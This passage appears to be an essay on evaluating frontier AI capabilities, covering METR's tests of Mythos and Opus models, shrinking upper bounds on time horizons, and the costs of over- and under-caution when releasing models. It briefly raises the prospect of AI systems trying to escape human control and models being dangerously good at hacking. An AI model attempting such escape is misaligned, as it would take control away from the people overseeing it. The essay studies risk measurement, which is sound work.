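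The absence of a public demonstration is reasonable evidence that a model lacks an ability, because thousands of users with their own scaffolds make a much larger elicitation effort than any laboratory can. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a success is to become public. Suppose that, if the model had the ability, there would be an 80% chance of a public demonstration within several weeks. If none appears in that time, the odds that the model has the ability fall to a fifth of what they were. If the chance were only 10%, the odds would fall by a tenth. A start-up that had automated its research might well announce it, or might keep the advantage to itself, while a criminal group would almost certainly keep its success secret.

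### A shortage of informative failures

To set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, a tester needs tasks that the model fails under good conditions, and such tasks are getting scarce. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June, it chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get an upper bound quickly. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR concluded that these tasks could not bound the model's capabilities.

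The problem was already visible with Opus 4.6, which passed more than 80% of METR's tasks. METR put its 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. The range is so wide because a handful of failures is too few to show clearly where the fitted curve falls. New tasks take a lot of work to make. Timing people on 50 tasks of about 32 hours each, with two people attempting each one, would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. That is more than a year and a half for one full-time employee, and a better model might pass all the tasks before the work was finished.

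Testers have turned to other evidence instead. In September, METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Mythos 5.1 mainly from known trends and information supplied by Anthropic, the model's developer, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten working days. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, finds that Anthropic is less confident in its own "low" rating for automated research because models have reached the top of the company's best task-based tests.

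By November the bound had become harder to defend. METR, this time with extensive access to private data, again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

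CRUX's second experiment shows that agents still fail many long, open-ended tasks under good conditions. But it included only two research questions, so it cannot give estimates as precise as those that hundreds of automatically scored tasks once gave. It also tested research skill, and a model that is mediocre at research can still be dangerously good at hacking.

Even a sound upper bound does not last long. Suppose a tester finds that a model's horizon is a quarter of the length that would be dangerous. If horizons double every 4.7 months, that margin will be gone in about nine months, and if they double every 2.9 months, in about six. If the test also understated the horizon sevenfold, there was never any margin. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to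 escape human control, and that it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

### The cost of too much caution

Overestimating a model also does harm. If a developer holds back a harmless model, customers go without a useful product and the developer loses revenue, perhaps to a less careful competitor. Some of those customers might have used the model for defence, since the skills needed to break into software also help in repairing it. Repeated false alarms can also make people less willing to act on a real one.

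Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists the delayed release of Mythos and the strict filters on biological questions among steps that were costly to Anthropic and good for safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the steps on Amodei's list had a substantial cost, but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Neither gives a figure for the cost of the delay.

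Generous testing conditions can lead testers to overestimate the danger an agent poses. A score reached with hundreds of attempts, perfect feedback and expert engineers may exceed anything a real attacker could manage, so a tester who adds a wide safety margin to it may be counting the same danger twice.

How cautious a developer should be depends on how the harm of releasing a dangerous model compares with the harm of delaying a harmless one. If the first is 100 times the second, a developer minimising expected harm should hold the model back whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above about 1%. If that chance is 20% before testing, failing a weak test that a dangerous model would pass only 30% of the time lowers it to 15%. Failing a good test instead, one that a dangerous model would pass 90% of the time, lowers it to 2.4%, which is still too high. Failing two good tests that are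 unlikely to share a fault lowers it to about 0.25%, and the developer can release the model.

If the harm were only ten times as bad as the delay, the limit would be about 9%, and one good test would be enough to justify release. The weak test would not be enough in either case. These numbers are invented, and real developers know neither the starting probability nor the size of the harm. The calculation also works only if a delay prevents the harm, which is doubtful when a competitor is about to release a similar model.
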